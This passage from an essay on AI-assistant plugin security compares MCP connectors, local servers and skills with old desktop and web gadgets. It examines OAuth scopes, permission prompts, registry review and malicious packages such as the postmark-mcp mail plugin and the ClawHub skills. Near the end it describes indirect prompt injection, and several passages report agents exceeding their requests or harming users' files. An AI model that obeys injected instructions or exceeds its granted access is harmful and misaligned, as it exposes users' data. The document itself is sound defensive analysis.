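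OpenAI allowed each plugin to communicate only with its own root domain and required it to ask for confirmation before requests that might change the user's data. Developers received an identifier for each user that lasted no more than a day. OpenAI also said it would remove plugins that changed after review.

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner studied the remaining risks in *LLM Platform Security*. They downloaded the manifests, lists of requests and privacy policies of the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023, and compared them with a list of possible attacks based partly on earlier research into websites, phones and smart-home devices. When a plugin looked risky, they installed it and tried the feature in question. They revised the list of attacks whenever they found a new kind or learned that one would not work.

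The researchers found 35 plugins that could collect excessive personal data, 27 that could help someone take over a user's account on another service, and 12 that could capture requests meant for a different plugin. They did not claim that any developer had misused these capabilities, and some of the risks could have come from bugs or from the design of OpenAI's platform.

Two plugins for managing remote computers show how much access a user could hand over. ChatSSHPlug asked users for their password or private key, and AutoInfra1 asked them to add its own key to the list of keys their computer accepted. Either developer could then have logged in and taken control of the machine. The Hotmail gadget on iGoogle had similarly asked for passwords.

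Another plugin, PDF Exporter, turned conversations into PDF files. When the researchers tried it on a conversation containing login details, ChatGPT sent those details to the developer. The plugin needed the text to convert it, so a narrower scope could have helped only by letting the user choose which messages to send.

OpenAI thanked the researchers but decided that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. Google had similarly told Robert Hansen that gadgets on gmodules.com could not steal its cookies. Both companies may have been right about their own systems, but most of the data at risk belonged to users. The researchers also heard from a plugin developer who had reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

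OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations in March 2024 and ended the remaining ones in April. By then it had introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that could contact outside services through "actions". Actions were structured much like plugins, so the closure is weak evidence that OpenAI had come to see the design as unsafe.

### How a remote connector gets its permissions

ChatGPT and Claude now both accept remote plugins built on the Model Context Protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification released in July, makes authorisation optional. A server that offers only public weather forecasts has no need for it. When a remote server does protect private data, it should use OAuth, and the process works like this:

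1. The assistant contacts the server without a token. The server refuses, and should name the scope that the request needs, such as "files:read".
2. The assistant sends the user through the OAuth sign-in for that scope and, if the user approves, receives a token.
3. If a later request needs more, such as permission to change a file, the server refuses again and names the additional scope. The assistant can then ask the user for a wider token.

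This follows least privilege better than Google's gadgets, which had to list all their scopes in advance. A user who only wants to read files never has to be asked for permission to change them.

How much access the assistant first requests depends on the server's developer. If the server does not name a scope at the first step, the assistant should request every scope on the server's published list, or name no scope if there is no list. The list is supposed to contain only what basic use requires, but the protocol cannot force a developer to keep it short. Permissions also accumulate, because an assistant that needs more access requests the new scope together with those it has already requested, so that the user does not lose access needed for other tasks. An assistant allowed to edit one file in March may therefore still be able to edit files in June.

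The specification is stricter about where tokens can go. A server must accept only tokens issued for it, and the assistant must not send it tokens from another server's sign-in service. A dishonest weather server should therefore never receive the token for the user's files. The July release added another check, described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). If a sign-in service identifies itself when it returns an approval, the assistant must confirm that the user was sent to that service. Apache Shindig needed a related check to stop one gadget from receiving the approval meant for another.

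### One Google Drive, several scopes

Google Drive is a useful test of these rules because Google offers both broad and narrow scopes for it. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* explains the main choices. The broadest scope, "drive", lets an app do whatever the user can do, including reading, deleting and sharing every file. The "drive.readonly" scope also covers every file, but the app can only view and download them. The "drive.file" scope covers only files that the user opens with the app or that the app creates. Google classes the first two as "restricted" and the last as "non-sensitive".

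Suppose someone wants a summary of a single budget spreadsheet. With drive.file, they select the spreadsheet in a window, and the assistant's connection cannot open the medical letters in the next folder. With drive.readonly, it can open the letters too. With drive, anyone who misused the connection could also share the letters with a stranger through Drive, without a second plugin to send them.

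The main assistants request broad access. OpenAI's *适用于 ChatGPT 的 Google 应用*, the Chinese version of its FAQ on Google apps, lists drive.readonly and, for actions that create, change, share or delete files, the full drive scope. xAI's *Google Drive* lists the same two scopes for its assistant, Grok, and marks the full one as optional. Google's instructions for connecting its own Drive MCP server to Claude and to Google's Antigravity specify drive.readonly and drive.file.

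| Connection | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Google Drive app | Every file the account can open | Any file the user could change, if write actions are on |
| Grok's Google Drive connector | Every file the account can open | Any file the user could change, if the user grants the optional scope |
| Google's Drive server | Every file the account can open | Files the app created or the user opened with it |

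Claude also has a ready-made Drive connector. Anthropic says that Google builds and runs it, so it probably uses the scopes in Google's instructions, though Anthropic's page does not name them. Anthropic's *Google Drive* also lists a file-sharing tool that Google's instructions do not.

Search is the best argument for letting an assistant read everything. People often ask an assistant to find a document because they do not remember where it is, so they cannot select it themselves. Google tells developers to use drive.file where possible, but accepts drive.readonly when choosing individual files does not suit the app. An assistant that searches a person's documents fits that exception reasonably well.

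The argument is weaker for changing files. Google's server lets an assistant search the whole Drive but edit far fewer files. If something goes wrong, the assistant may leak any document but cannot delete them all. This is less convenient for users, who may have to open an old document with the app before the assistant can edit it. OpenAI's choice avoids that step for people who want ChatGPT to update any file they mention. But many people mainly want summaries and would lose little if write access stayed narrow.

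Claude and ChatGPT users can also attach a file from Drive by hand. This limits what enters the conversation, but not what the connection can reach if it already has drive.readonly. A user who always picks files this way may therefore think the permission is narrower than it is.

ChatGPT's Gmail app requests Google's "gmail.modify" scope, which allows all reading and writing except immediate permanent deletion. Google has separate scopes for reading mail and for sending it, so an assistant that only summarises messages could request just the read scope.

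### Who grants access, and for how long

An individual user has limited control over the scopes. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users who left out some Google permissions to go back and choose "Select all". Users can connect fewer Google apps, but they must approve every permission requested for each app they connect. This is better than the single confirmation that the forum user georgetoon saw for a dictionary gadget, because users can connect a calendar without connecting Drive.

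Organisations have finer control than individual users. According to OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT*, a ChatGPT administrator chooses which actions to enable, such as searching or editing, and a Google administrator decides whether to approve the scopes those actions need. Either can block editing for everyone in the organisation. In some Enterprise workspaces, administrators can also exclude whole shared drives. A person using ChatGPT at home lacks these protections and may have nobody to ask about the risks.

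Administrators can also widen access. OpenAI lets them install a plugin for the whole workspace by default, though members may still need to connect their own accounts. For Google Drive, an administrator can grant read-only access to the organisation's Drive, and ChatGPT then copies the files and permissions for its users. Employees do not have to do anything, so they make no decision about their own files.

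A team can limit what a shared connector reaches even when its scopes are broad. Anyone in a channel where the connector is on can ask Claude to read whatever the connector's Google account can access, and the administrator can't choose the scopes. Anthropic therefore tells administrators to create a separate Google account for the connector. The account starts with access to nothing, and the team shares only the folders and calendars that Claude needs. Individuals could do the same, but they would have to manage a second account and share files with it.

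Permission granted through OAuth can outlast the access token. A Google access token expires after an hour, but an assistant can use a refresh token to get new ones without asking the user. Google recommends this to people who don't want to sign in every hour. The connection then generally lasts until someone revokes it, as it did with Google's gadgets. OpenAI keeps existing Google connections when it introduces new scopes, although a user may have to reconnect before using a feature that needs a new scope.

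Disconnecting an app stops future access but does not necessarily remove what the assistant has already read. Anthropic keeps data from a connector with the chat in which Claude retrieved it, so deleting the chat deletes the data. xAI says it stores no files from Drive. OpenAI says existing conversations and saved memories remain until the user deletes them. The Chinese edition of its guidance adds that ChatGPT may keep an indexed copy of a connected app's content and delete it within 30 days of disconnection. Google set the same 30-day limit in 2006 for the copies that Google Desktop left on Google's servers.

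Separately from OAuth, the host may ask the user to approve a particular action. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can show a card that describes the action and lets the user allow it once or decline it. Google's MCP servers also request confirmation themselves before sensitive actions such as sharing or trashing a file. A company that holds the data can therefore require confirmation even if the assistant's developer does not. However, it still relies on the assistant's software to show the request to the user and return the answer accurately.

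### When a service mixes up its customers

Even well-chosen scopes protect data only if the service behind the connector enforces them. In May 2025 Asana, a project management software company, opened an MCP server that let customers use their project data in AI assistants. In June it discovered a bug that could have shown one company's data to the server's users at other companies. The bug potentially affected about 1,000 customers, and Asana took the server offline for nearly two weeks.

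The separation between customers failed inside Asana's own service, so a sandbox on a customer's computer could not have fixed it. The failure did not require a model to misunderstand anything, a malicious plugin, or instructions hidden in a document, and it could have happened even if users had approved exactly the access they intended. This kind of mistake is old in online software and could have happened on an ordinary website, but the new server added another place where Asana could make it.

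Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that a connection that appears to involve only a user and an app may span several systems and organisations. Each one has to keep track of whose data it is handling. The July specification helps a little by requiring servers to label some results "public" or "private", so that caches shared between users can store only the public ones. If a developer labels a private file as public by mistake, a shared cache could still give it to the wrong person.

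### Local servers with the user's own rights

The OAuth process does not apply to most plugins on the user's own computer. Under the specification, a local server should instead get its credentials from its environment, which usually means a key stored in a settings file. Whoever created the key decides what it permits. The key controls access to an outside service, such as an online code library, but does not affect which files the server can open on the computer.

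An AI assistant plugin can usually reach any file that the user's account can. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a typical local server runs as a separate process with the user's own file permissions. When the host asks the user whether a tool may run, it does not restrict the server to the files mentioned in the request. A person who approves "show the changes in this project" may think they have approved access to one folder, but the server could already read the user's other files. Running as a separate process protects those files no better than it did with Windows gadgets.

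Claude's desktop extensions made local servers easier to install. An extension is a zip archive that contains the server and a manifest, and the user can install it without editing settings files. Microsoft packaged Windows gadgets in nearly the same way. Without a sandbox, extensions also have much the same reach as gadgets did, although their manifests contain more information.

The Model Context Protocol has a feature called Roots that lets a host tell a server which folders to work in. Roots leaves enforcement to the server or the host, so a carelessly written server could ignore the list. The July 2026 release deprecated Roots and advised developers to name folders in tool requests or in the server's settings instead. Roots will keep working for at least a year. Users lose little protection because Roots never confined a server by itself, but the protocol has not added a stronger replacement.

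*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) contrasts MCP servers with Android, where the operating system checks an app's permission whenever it tries to use the camera or the user's location. MCP servers have no such system, so each developer writes their own checks. Some servers check nothing. Many ask for authorisation once and save the result without recording which program asked, so a user might authorise a server for one assistant and unknowingly authorise it for every other program that can call it. Fewer servers ask again when a new assistant connects.

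Many local servers legitimately need broad access. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) found that they commonly read and write files, and that they also contact websites, start other programs and change system settings. A programming assistant may need to do all of these. But as Teutsch argued about gadgets, the needs of one server do not justify giving every server the same access. VS Code's optional sandbox is one way to limit that access.

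### How many servers can reach more than they need

Huang and colleagues tried to measure the mismatch between what MCP servers are for and what they can access. They collected 21,097 server listings from nine registries, of which 17,919 had open source code. They then selected local servers that they could install and run, and examined 4,806 of them. They used a language model to sort these by purpose and found that 787, or 16.4%, could access files even though their category was not file access.

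Huang and colleagues treat the one-in-six figure as a rough sign of where to look, not a count of dangerous servers. A server that gives an assistant a memory, for instance, has to save that memory somewhere. The results also mostly describe servers written in languages that were easy to run, rather than all MCP servers. About 86% of the Python servers the researchers tried to start did so, but only 12% of those written in Rust. The figure doesn't reflect how widely each server is used, because a registry lists a server that nobody uses alongside one with thousands of users.

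Their tests of individual tools are stronger evidence. For each suspicious tool, they worked out which files it needed for its job and placed a file of fake credentials somewhere else on the computer. They then ran three tests:

1. Without a sandbox, could a harmful request make the tool return the fake credentials?
2. Inside a sandbox that allowed only the files the tool needed, did a normal request still work?
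3. Inside the same sandbox, did the harmful request fail?

They confirmed 150 cases that passed all three. A server can have several faulty tools, so these cases may involve fewer than 150 servers. The tests began with the harmful request already chosen, so they show what the servers would allow, not how often an attacker could get a model to make such a request.

Anthropic's server for Git, a system that records changes to software projects, did not check that a file belonged to the project the user had selected. One tool could add a file from outside the project to the next set of changes, and another tool would then display its contents. Another published flaw affected the Filesystem MCP Server, which compared folder names by their opening characters, so permission for a folder called "work" could also allow access to one called "work-private".

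As with Microsoft's gadgets in 2007, broad permissions made ordinary mistakes dangerous. The 150 cases also support the test that Brown's proposal for gadgets suggested, because a narrow sandbox stopped the leak and left the tool usable. This result is partly due to selection, since Huang and colleagues counted a case only if the sandbox worked. Still, the cases show that 150 real tools could do the normal task in the test with less access than they had.

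Remote servers are harder to count. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes four searches in July 2026 that confirmed about 640 active MCP servers on the open internet, 414 of which the researchers tested. An estimate from May put the number of related addresses at more than 21,000. The third search found 464 servers, and 193 of them were gone by the fourth, three days later. Some may have been experiments, but a user who connects to such a short-lived server has little history to judge it by.

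### Skills

A skill is a folder that gives a model instructions for a particular kind of work, such as preparing a company's expense reports. Anthropic introduced skills for Claude in October 2025, and other developers have since adopted the format. The folder contains a text file with a name, a short description and the instructions. The model receives the description at the start and reads the rest when a task seems to call for it. The folder can also contain scripts, which the model can run through the host.

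A skill has no access scope of its own. It does not sign in to anything, so there is no approval page where a user could grant it access to the calendar but not the contacts. The user or administrator who adds a skill accepts all its instructions together, and they stay available until someone removes or disables it. Their effect depends on the other tools the model has. A skill for expense reports can do very little in an assistant with no plugins, but if the assistant is connected to the user's mail and files, the skill can direct the model to use both.

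Any scripts in a skill run wherever the host runs the model's code. In Claude's web version, this is a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, separate from the user's computer. A coding assistant on the user's machine may run the same script with access to the user's files, depending on its sandbox and settings. A person can read a skill's instructions more easily than a gadget's code, but they also need to know what else the model can reach to tell what the skill might do.

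### Plugin interfaces return to the frame

Some plugins now display their own buttons, maps and forms inside the conversation, much as gadgets displayed theirs on a home page. Model Context Protocol (2026) includes an official extension for this called MCP Apps. The server supplies a small web page, and the host displays it in a sandboxed frame. If the host is a website, it must serve the frame from a different origin than its own. Google took the same precaution by putting most of its gadgets on gmodules.com.

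The new frames benefit from fixes browser makers made in the gadget years. The frame and the host exchange messages through postMessage, a browser feature that Barth and colleagues helped to secure. The host can also have the browser limit which outside addresses the frame may contact, and under MCP Apps the developer must list these addresses in advance. iGoogle's gadgets had no such list. A map plugin, for example, can load images from its map service while the browser blocks connections to other addresses.

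ChatGPT's apps also use a restricted frame, and OpenAI has supported the shared standard, so a developer can write one interface for several assistants. The frame confines only the interface the user sees, not the developer's server or the results sent to the model.

### Gadgets and plugins side by side

Local servers are the closest match to Windows gadgets, because both usually run with the user's own rights. Remote connectors resemble the web gadgets that read account data through OAuth, but tend to hold more of it. Skills have no good equivalent among gadgets. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though some hosts may be stricter.

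| Component | File access | Network access | Separation | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows gadgets | Any file the user's account could open | Any address the account could reach | No sandbox | The user, once, at installation; companies could block gadgets |
| Google's web gadgets | None on the computer; online data if the user granted a scope | Outside servers | A frame on another domain for most; none for inlined gadgets | The user, who added the gadget and approved any scopes |
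| Remote connectors | Online files within the scope, often a whole account | Any address the developer's server can reach | Code runs on the developer's server; results share a conversation | The user, and often administrators at work |
| Local servers | Usually any file the user's account can open | Usually any address | A separate process; a sandbox in some hosts | The user, at installation and sometimes for each call |
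| Skills | Whatever the host lets the model and its code open | Whatever the host allows | The host's sandbox for code, if it has one; none for instructions | The user or administrator who adds the skill |

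## Whether user consent and store review protect data

Most plugins reach a user's data only after somebody has approved them. Platform owners who regard a plugin as software the user chose to run rely on that approval and on any checks a store makes before offering the plugin. Both help, but users approve nearly everything an assistant asks them to, and a store's checks cannot detect changes the developer makes afterward.

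### Warnings before a Windows gadget ran

When a user opened a downloaded gadget, Windows displayed a warning before unpacking the files. According to Teutsch, the warning included information about the author and a notice that the file carried some risk. A list of permissions would not have helped, because every gadget had full trust and the list would have been the same for all of them.

The warning depended on whether the developer had signed the package with a certificate, which identifies the publisher. SecureTest reports that a signed gadget triggered a yellow alert with fairly mild wording, while an unsigned one triggered a red alert that strongly advised users to run only software from publishers they trusted.

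Microsoft had left signing optional to spare hobbyists the cost. SecureTest found a certificate for £119.95 a year. A criminal could easily buy one, perhaps with a stolen credit card, and get the milder warning, while an honest hobbyist who found that too much to spend on giving away a clock got the frightening one. A signature helps to show who published a package and whether anyone has altered it since, but it does not show what the gadget does. Companies could require signatures on their own computers, though the rule did not affect gadgets that users had already installed.

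In the 2007 mailing-list discussion that Raff had joined as avivra, Roger Grimes said he had tested the installation and counted at least three warnings that the code could be harmful, or five if the gadget was unsigned. Peter Gutmann answered that the number was irrelevant because of what he called the "dancing bunnies" problem, in which people who want to see dancing bunnies would click through "a hundred or a thousand warnings" to get to them.

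Grimes and Gutmann disagreed less than this suggests. Brown's reply quotes Grimes as accepting that "many end-users will ignore any warning". Grimes was less worried than Gutmann partly because administrators could control which gadgets their staff installed, but that does not help people at home. Neither had figures for how often people refused a gadget.

### Who reads a permission screen

Researchers at Berkeley measured something similar on phones a few years later. In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. Google did not review apps at the time, so users' protection depended heavily on whether they read the list. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones.

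In both the survey and the laboratory study, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% did not know that permissions existed. The survey showed each person three permission warnings, chosen at random from a set of eleven, and asked what each one allowed. Only 3% answered all three correctly. The researchers had also misunderstood one of the warnings, and had to revise the correct answer to their camera question after discovering that any app could view or change the phone's photos without permission.

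Gutmann was right about most people, but a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time when they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that this careful minority might protect everyone else by writing reviews. That could work when an app requests a plainly unnecessary permission, such as a wallpaper app requesting permission to send text messages, but it is less likely to work for a mail plugin, because its request for access to mail is reasonable.

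### How people answer an AI agent's prompts

An AI assistant can ask for approval before each tool call, so users have many more chances to refuse than they had with gadgets, but they rarely do. In spring 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

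Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired a research company to run an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. During each tester's coding task, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

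The testers had no projects at risk, so real users might be more careful, but low stakes don't easily explain why the testers became worse at spotting danger as they saw more prompts. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

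Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned permission prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents harming people's files, attributes 105 of the reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not explain what would happen. For instance, a prompt may name a script without showing what it does, so even a user who reads the whole prompt cannot make an informed choice.

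People do better when prompts are few and easy to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action. Another relied on a model to review them. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

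The 35 people who used rules did worst, letting through 148 of 245 unrequested actions, or about 60%. The group that judged every action blocked about 60%, roughly 20 percentage points more than the group with rules. The people with rules had mostly avoided deciding in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that got through, they approved 133 themselves when the agent asked.

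The three-in-five rate in Yan's study is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, about familiar matters such as purchases and emails, and should have refused more than a third of the actions. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command in a long run of routine ones. Real use of a coding agent is closer to Anthropic's test, and other users may face similar conditions as assistants do more everyday work.

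Another problem, which software practitioners described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), is that agents sometimes did more than they were asked while staying inside the workspace they were allowed to use. The study recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone, which would at least help people decide what needs their attention.

Anthropic instead made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In the spring, the check missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes. Even so, the check may be safer than asking a tired person for approval. But it weakens the argument from consent, because a company can hardly claim that users accepted the risk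 of an action its own software approved.

### What the gadget gallery checked

Review by a store could protect users who don't read warnings. Microsoft's gallery was stricter than Windows. SecureTest lists reasons the gallery gave for rejecting a gadget, including no signature from a trusted authority, a failed antivirus scan and code that caused errors. Gadgets also had to respect copyright, trademarks and the terms of service.

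The gallery's rules could keep out known malware and broken gadgets. None of the rules that SecureTest lists required checking whether a gadget needed the access it had. Users could also install gadgets from other websites, where the gallery's rules did not apply.

SecureTest did not establish how closely Microsoft examined each submission, but the gallery accepted a test gadget that SecureTest uploaded. The gadget was for Microsoft's personal web pages and loaded its content from an outside server. SecureTest pointed out that the owner of such a gadget could show a reviewer harmless weather data and replace it with something else after approval.

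Tom Stracener, who demonstrated attacks on Google's gadgets in 2008, told William Jackson that nobody could be sure what a gadget was doing without looking at its code. That was a fair criticism of a directory that anyone could add to, but reading the code would not have been enough to show what SecureTest's gadget was doing.

### A mail plugin that changed in an update

AI plugins have the same weakness. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The plugin, postmark-mcp, let an assistant send email through the Postmark service. Its developer had copied a legitimate project and published it under the same name on npm, a public package registry. The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly sent the developer a copy of every email.

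Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package.

Koi estimated that 300 organisations might have been sending the developer between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which it described as guesswork. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* counts just over 1,643 downloads before removal. If that is the total for all versions, the package was downloaded at the weekly rate Koi used for little more than a week, and fewer people may have relied on it than Koi's account suggests. Koi also sells a product that detects such packages. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes the same behaviour in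 the same version, so the existence of the harmful line is not in doubt.

Consent and a narrow access scope would not have helped much, because people had installed the plugin to send email and it misused that ability. A prompt before each email would not have revealed the problem either. The user would have seen the message and recipient that the model chose, but the plugin added another recipient afterwards. Anthropic's automated check examines the model's requests, so it would probably have missed the added recipient too.

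A careful reviewer could have correctly approved any of the first 15 versions. An approval applies only to the code as it was at the time, and a plugin can change afterwards in several ways. Its developer can publish an update, as happened here. Like SecureTest's gadget, an unchanged plugin can load new content from elsewhere. A remote connector can change without the user downloading anything, because its code runs on the developer's server. Microsoft warned in 2012 that gadgets could change at any time, a risk that its installation warnings could not address.

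Users can protect themselves from a bad update by staying on a version that someone has checked, but they also miss fixes. Someone who refused all updates in 2007 would have kept the flaw in Microsoft's Feed Headlines gadget.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The largest test of plugin review so far involves OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026. Its users can add skills from a public registry, ClawHub. At first, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing there required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old.

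OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto* counted 28 malicious skills uploaded between January 27 and 29, and another 386 between January 31 and February 2. Most were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools, and they led users to install programs that stole passwords and digital wallet keys.

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub were malicious, about one in eight. SC Media reports that 335 of them appeared to come from one campaign. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Another security team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by February 5, so the counts depend on how researchers search and perhaps on whether they include skills already removed. By any of these counts, the original entry rules failed seriously.

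OpenClaw responded in early February by scanning every new skill with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware. A language model also reads the skill's instructions and code and summarises what they do. ClawHub automatically approves skills classed as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills daily, which is sensible because skills can change after approval. OpenClaw told users that this was "not a silver bullet" and that a clean scan did not make a skill safe.

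Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the ClawHub registry from February to May and found five harmful skills that its scans had missed. One offered advice on financial products. Each time someone used it, it fetched a list of recommendations from its publisher's website, with links that earned the publisher money. The publisher could therefore change the advice at any time without changing the skill that ClawHub had scanned.

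OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. In June it began working with NVIDIA to analyse skills and document what each one does.

Using several scanners may not settle whether a skill is safe. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners that ClawHub uses and found that they disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38%. A registry could lose thousands of harmless skills if it removed everything any scanner flagged, but it could leave malicious ones available if it waited for all three to agree.

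Store review is difficult partly because malicious skills are rare. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined 66,157 skills on ClawHub on April 20 and confirmed 627 as malicious, slightly less than 1%. A scanner that wrongly flagged only 5% of the harmless ones would produce about 3,300 false alarms, or about five for every confirmed malicious skill. Someone would then have to sort through them, in a registry that nearly doubled in size in 91 days.

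Still, 1% is much lower than Koi's one in eight. The studies used different methods, and *From Instructions to Exploits* may have missed some malicious skills, so it is uncertain how far the rate actually fell. But the February removals and the new scans probably made ClawHub considerably safer than in its first weeks.

### Whether removal is fast enough

Defenders of central review can reply that no store catches everything, so a store should be judged by how quickly it removes a harmful plugin once someone finds it. Of the 627 malicious skills on ClawHub in April, only 23 were still identifiable in the registry by July 15, and all 23 were labeled malicious or suspicious. This is a good result, but it does not show how long each skill had been available or who removed it.

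Other cases give a better idea of the timing.

| Case | How long it took to find | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | About nine days or less after the harmful update of September 17, 2025 | The developer deleted it after Koi made contact |
| A fake ClawHub tool | Unknown; Snyk found it on February 2, 2026 | Gone on February 3, but a close copy stayed up |
| A password-stealing skill on ClawHub | Unknown; researchers disclosed it in March 2026 | Still available in mid-May; deleted after Unit 42 reported it |
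| Look-alike skills on skills.sh | At least three weeks; they were popular by July 11, 2026, and Zenity Labs noticed them on August 1 | Removed by August 7 |

Removal is often quick once the people who can act know about the problem. The tool in the second row disappeared within a day, though Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that the copy already had nearly 100 installations. In the slowest case in the table, the skill remained available for at least six weeks after researchers had made the danger public, and VirusTotal still rated it clean.

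Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) notes that skills.sh, a registry run by the web company Vercel, had added scanners from three security companies. Attackers copied real skills on the registry under similar names. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* explains that they kept the copies harmless while installations grew, and only later added instructions to steal passwords and keys. Most of the delay in stopping the attack came before anyone noticed it.

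Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* found that one family of these skills displayed a total of more than 1.7 million installs. The number of victims could be smaller, because one person can install several skills or the same skill many times. A user who took the install count as a sign of quality would have been misled, as would a reviewer who judged the skills by their early versions.

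None of this is clearly faster than it was in the gadget years. Google said in 2008 that it blacklisted malicious gadgets immediately, and Microsoft closed its entire gallery on the day of its 2012 advisory. Today's registries have better tools for finding harmful code, and many more researchers are looking for it, but they also have far more to check and face attackers who can wait before doing harm.

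Even a few days can be too long, because a malicious skill may need only one run to copy a password. Daily scans can limit the number of victims but don't help the first ones. Similarly, the emails that postmark-mcp copied could not be recovered once the developer had them.

Removing a plugin from a registry also does not remove it from people's computers. Koi warned that installed copies of postmark-mcp would keep forwarding email after the package disappeared from npm. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Vercel and Microsoft had removed the skills they knew about in the skills.sh campaign, but users had to delete their own copies by hand. Microsoft's 2008 update for blocking individual gadgets partly solved this problem because it also worked on copies already installed. An AI host could do the same for local servers and skills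 by checking them against a list of known malicious ones before running them.

Such a list would also need to cover copies. In November 2026, the security company AIR Security reported that someone had been publishing fake "improved" versions of popular skills since July, and that these installed a password stealer on Windows. The original account was gone, but ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 487 public code repositories still contained the malware on November 26, most of them copies of other repositories. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that one of the fake skills was still listed on skills.sh, where it had passed all three security scans.

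## How data crosses between plugins when a model is the host

Users approve plugins and stores review them one at a time, but an assistant uses them together. Because the plugins share one conversation, two non-malicious plugins can together leak a document even if neither exceeds its access scope. Programmers encountered a simpler form of this problem in the 1970s, when a program at a computing company destroyed the company's billing records because a customer had effectively instructed it to.

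### The compiler with two masters

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler shared by customers of Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. A customer could name a file, and the compiler would write debugging information there. The compiler also collected statistics for Tymshare in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging information, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

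The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to change the billing file, although the customer did not. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources. It used Tymshare's authority to write statistics and should have used the customer's to write debugging information, but it had no way to indicate which one it was using.

Hardy found problems with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could have refused to write to any file in its own directory, but someone might have had a legitimate reason to write there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. Tymshare changed the system so that a program could choose between two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities,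 which are like keys that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not pass one for the billing file without having access to it.

Hardy also pointed out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written. It became unsafe later, when Tymshare gave the compiler a permission it needed for a different job. The same can happen to an AI plugin. Someone may safely use a read-only mail plugin for months in an assistant that has no way to send anything. If they then add a plugin that posts messages, their mail can leak through it. A second review of the mail plugin would find nothing wrong, because the plugin hasn't changed.

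### Instructions hidden in the data

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) gave the first full account of how this weakness affects AI assistants. A language model on its own takes input only from the person typing. Once an application lets the model retrieve web pages or emails and call other services, an attacker can reach it remotely by leaving text where the model is likely to retrieve it, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues classified the possible attacks using older ideas from computer security, and demonstrated some of them on applications they had built for the purpose and on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant.

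The attack works because the model reads a tool result, such as a stranger's email, along with the user's request, and either may trigger its next tool call. Labelling the email as outside content does not reliably prevent this, for the reasons David C gave.

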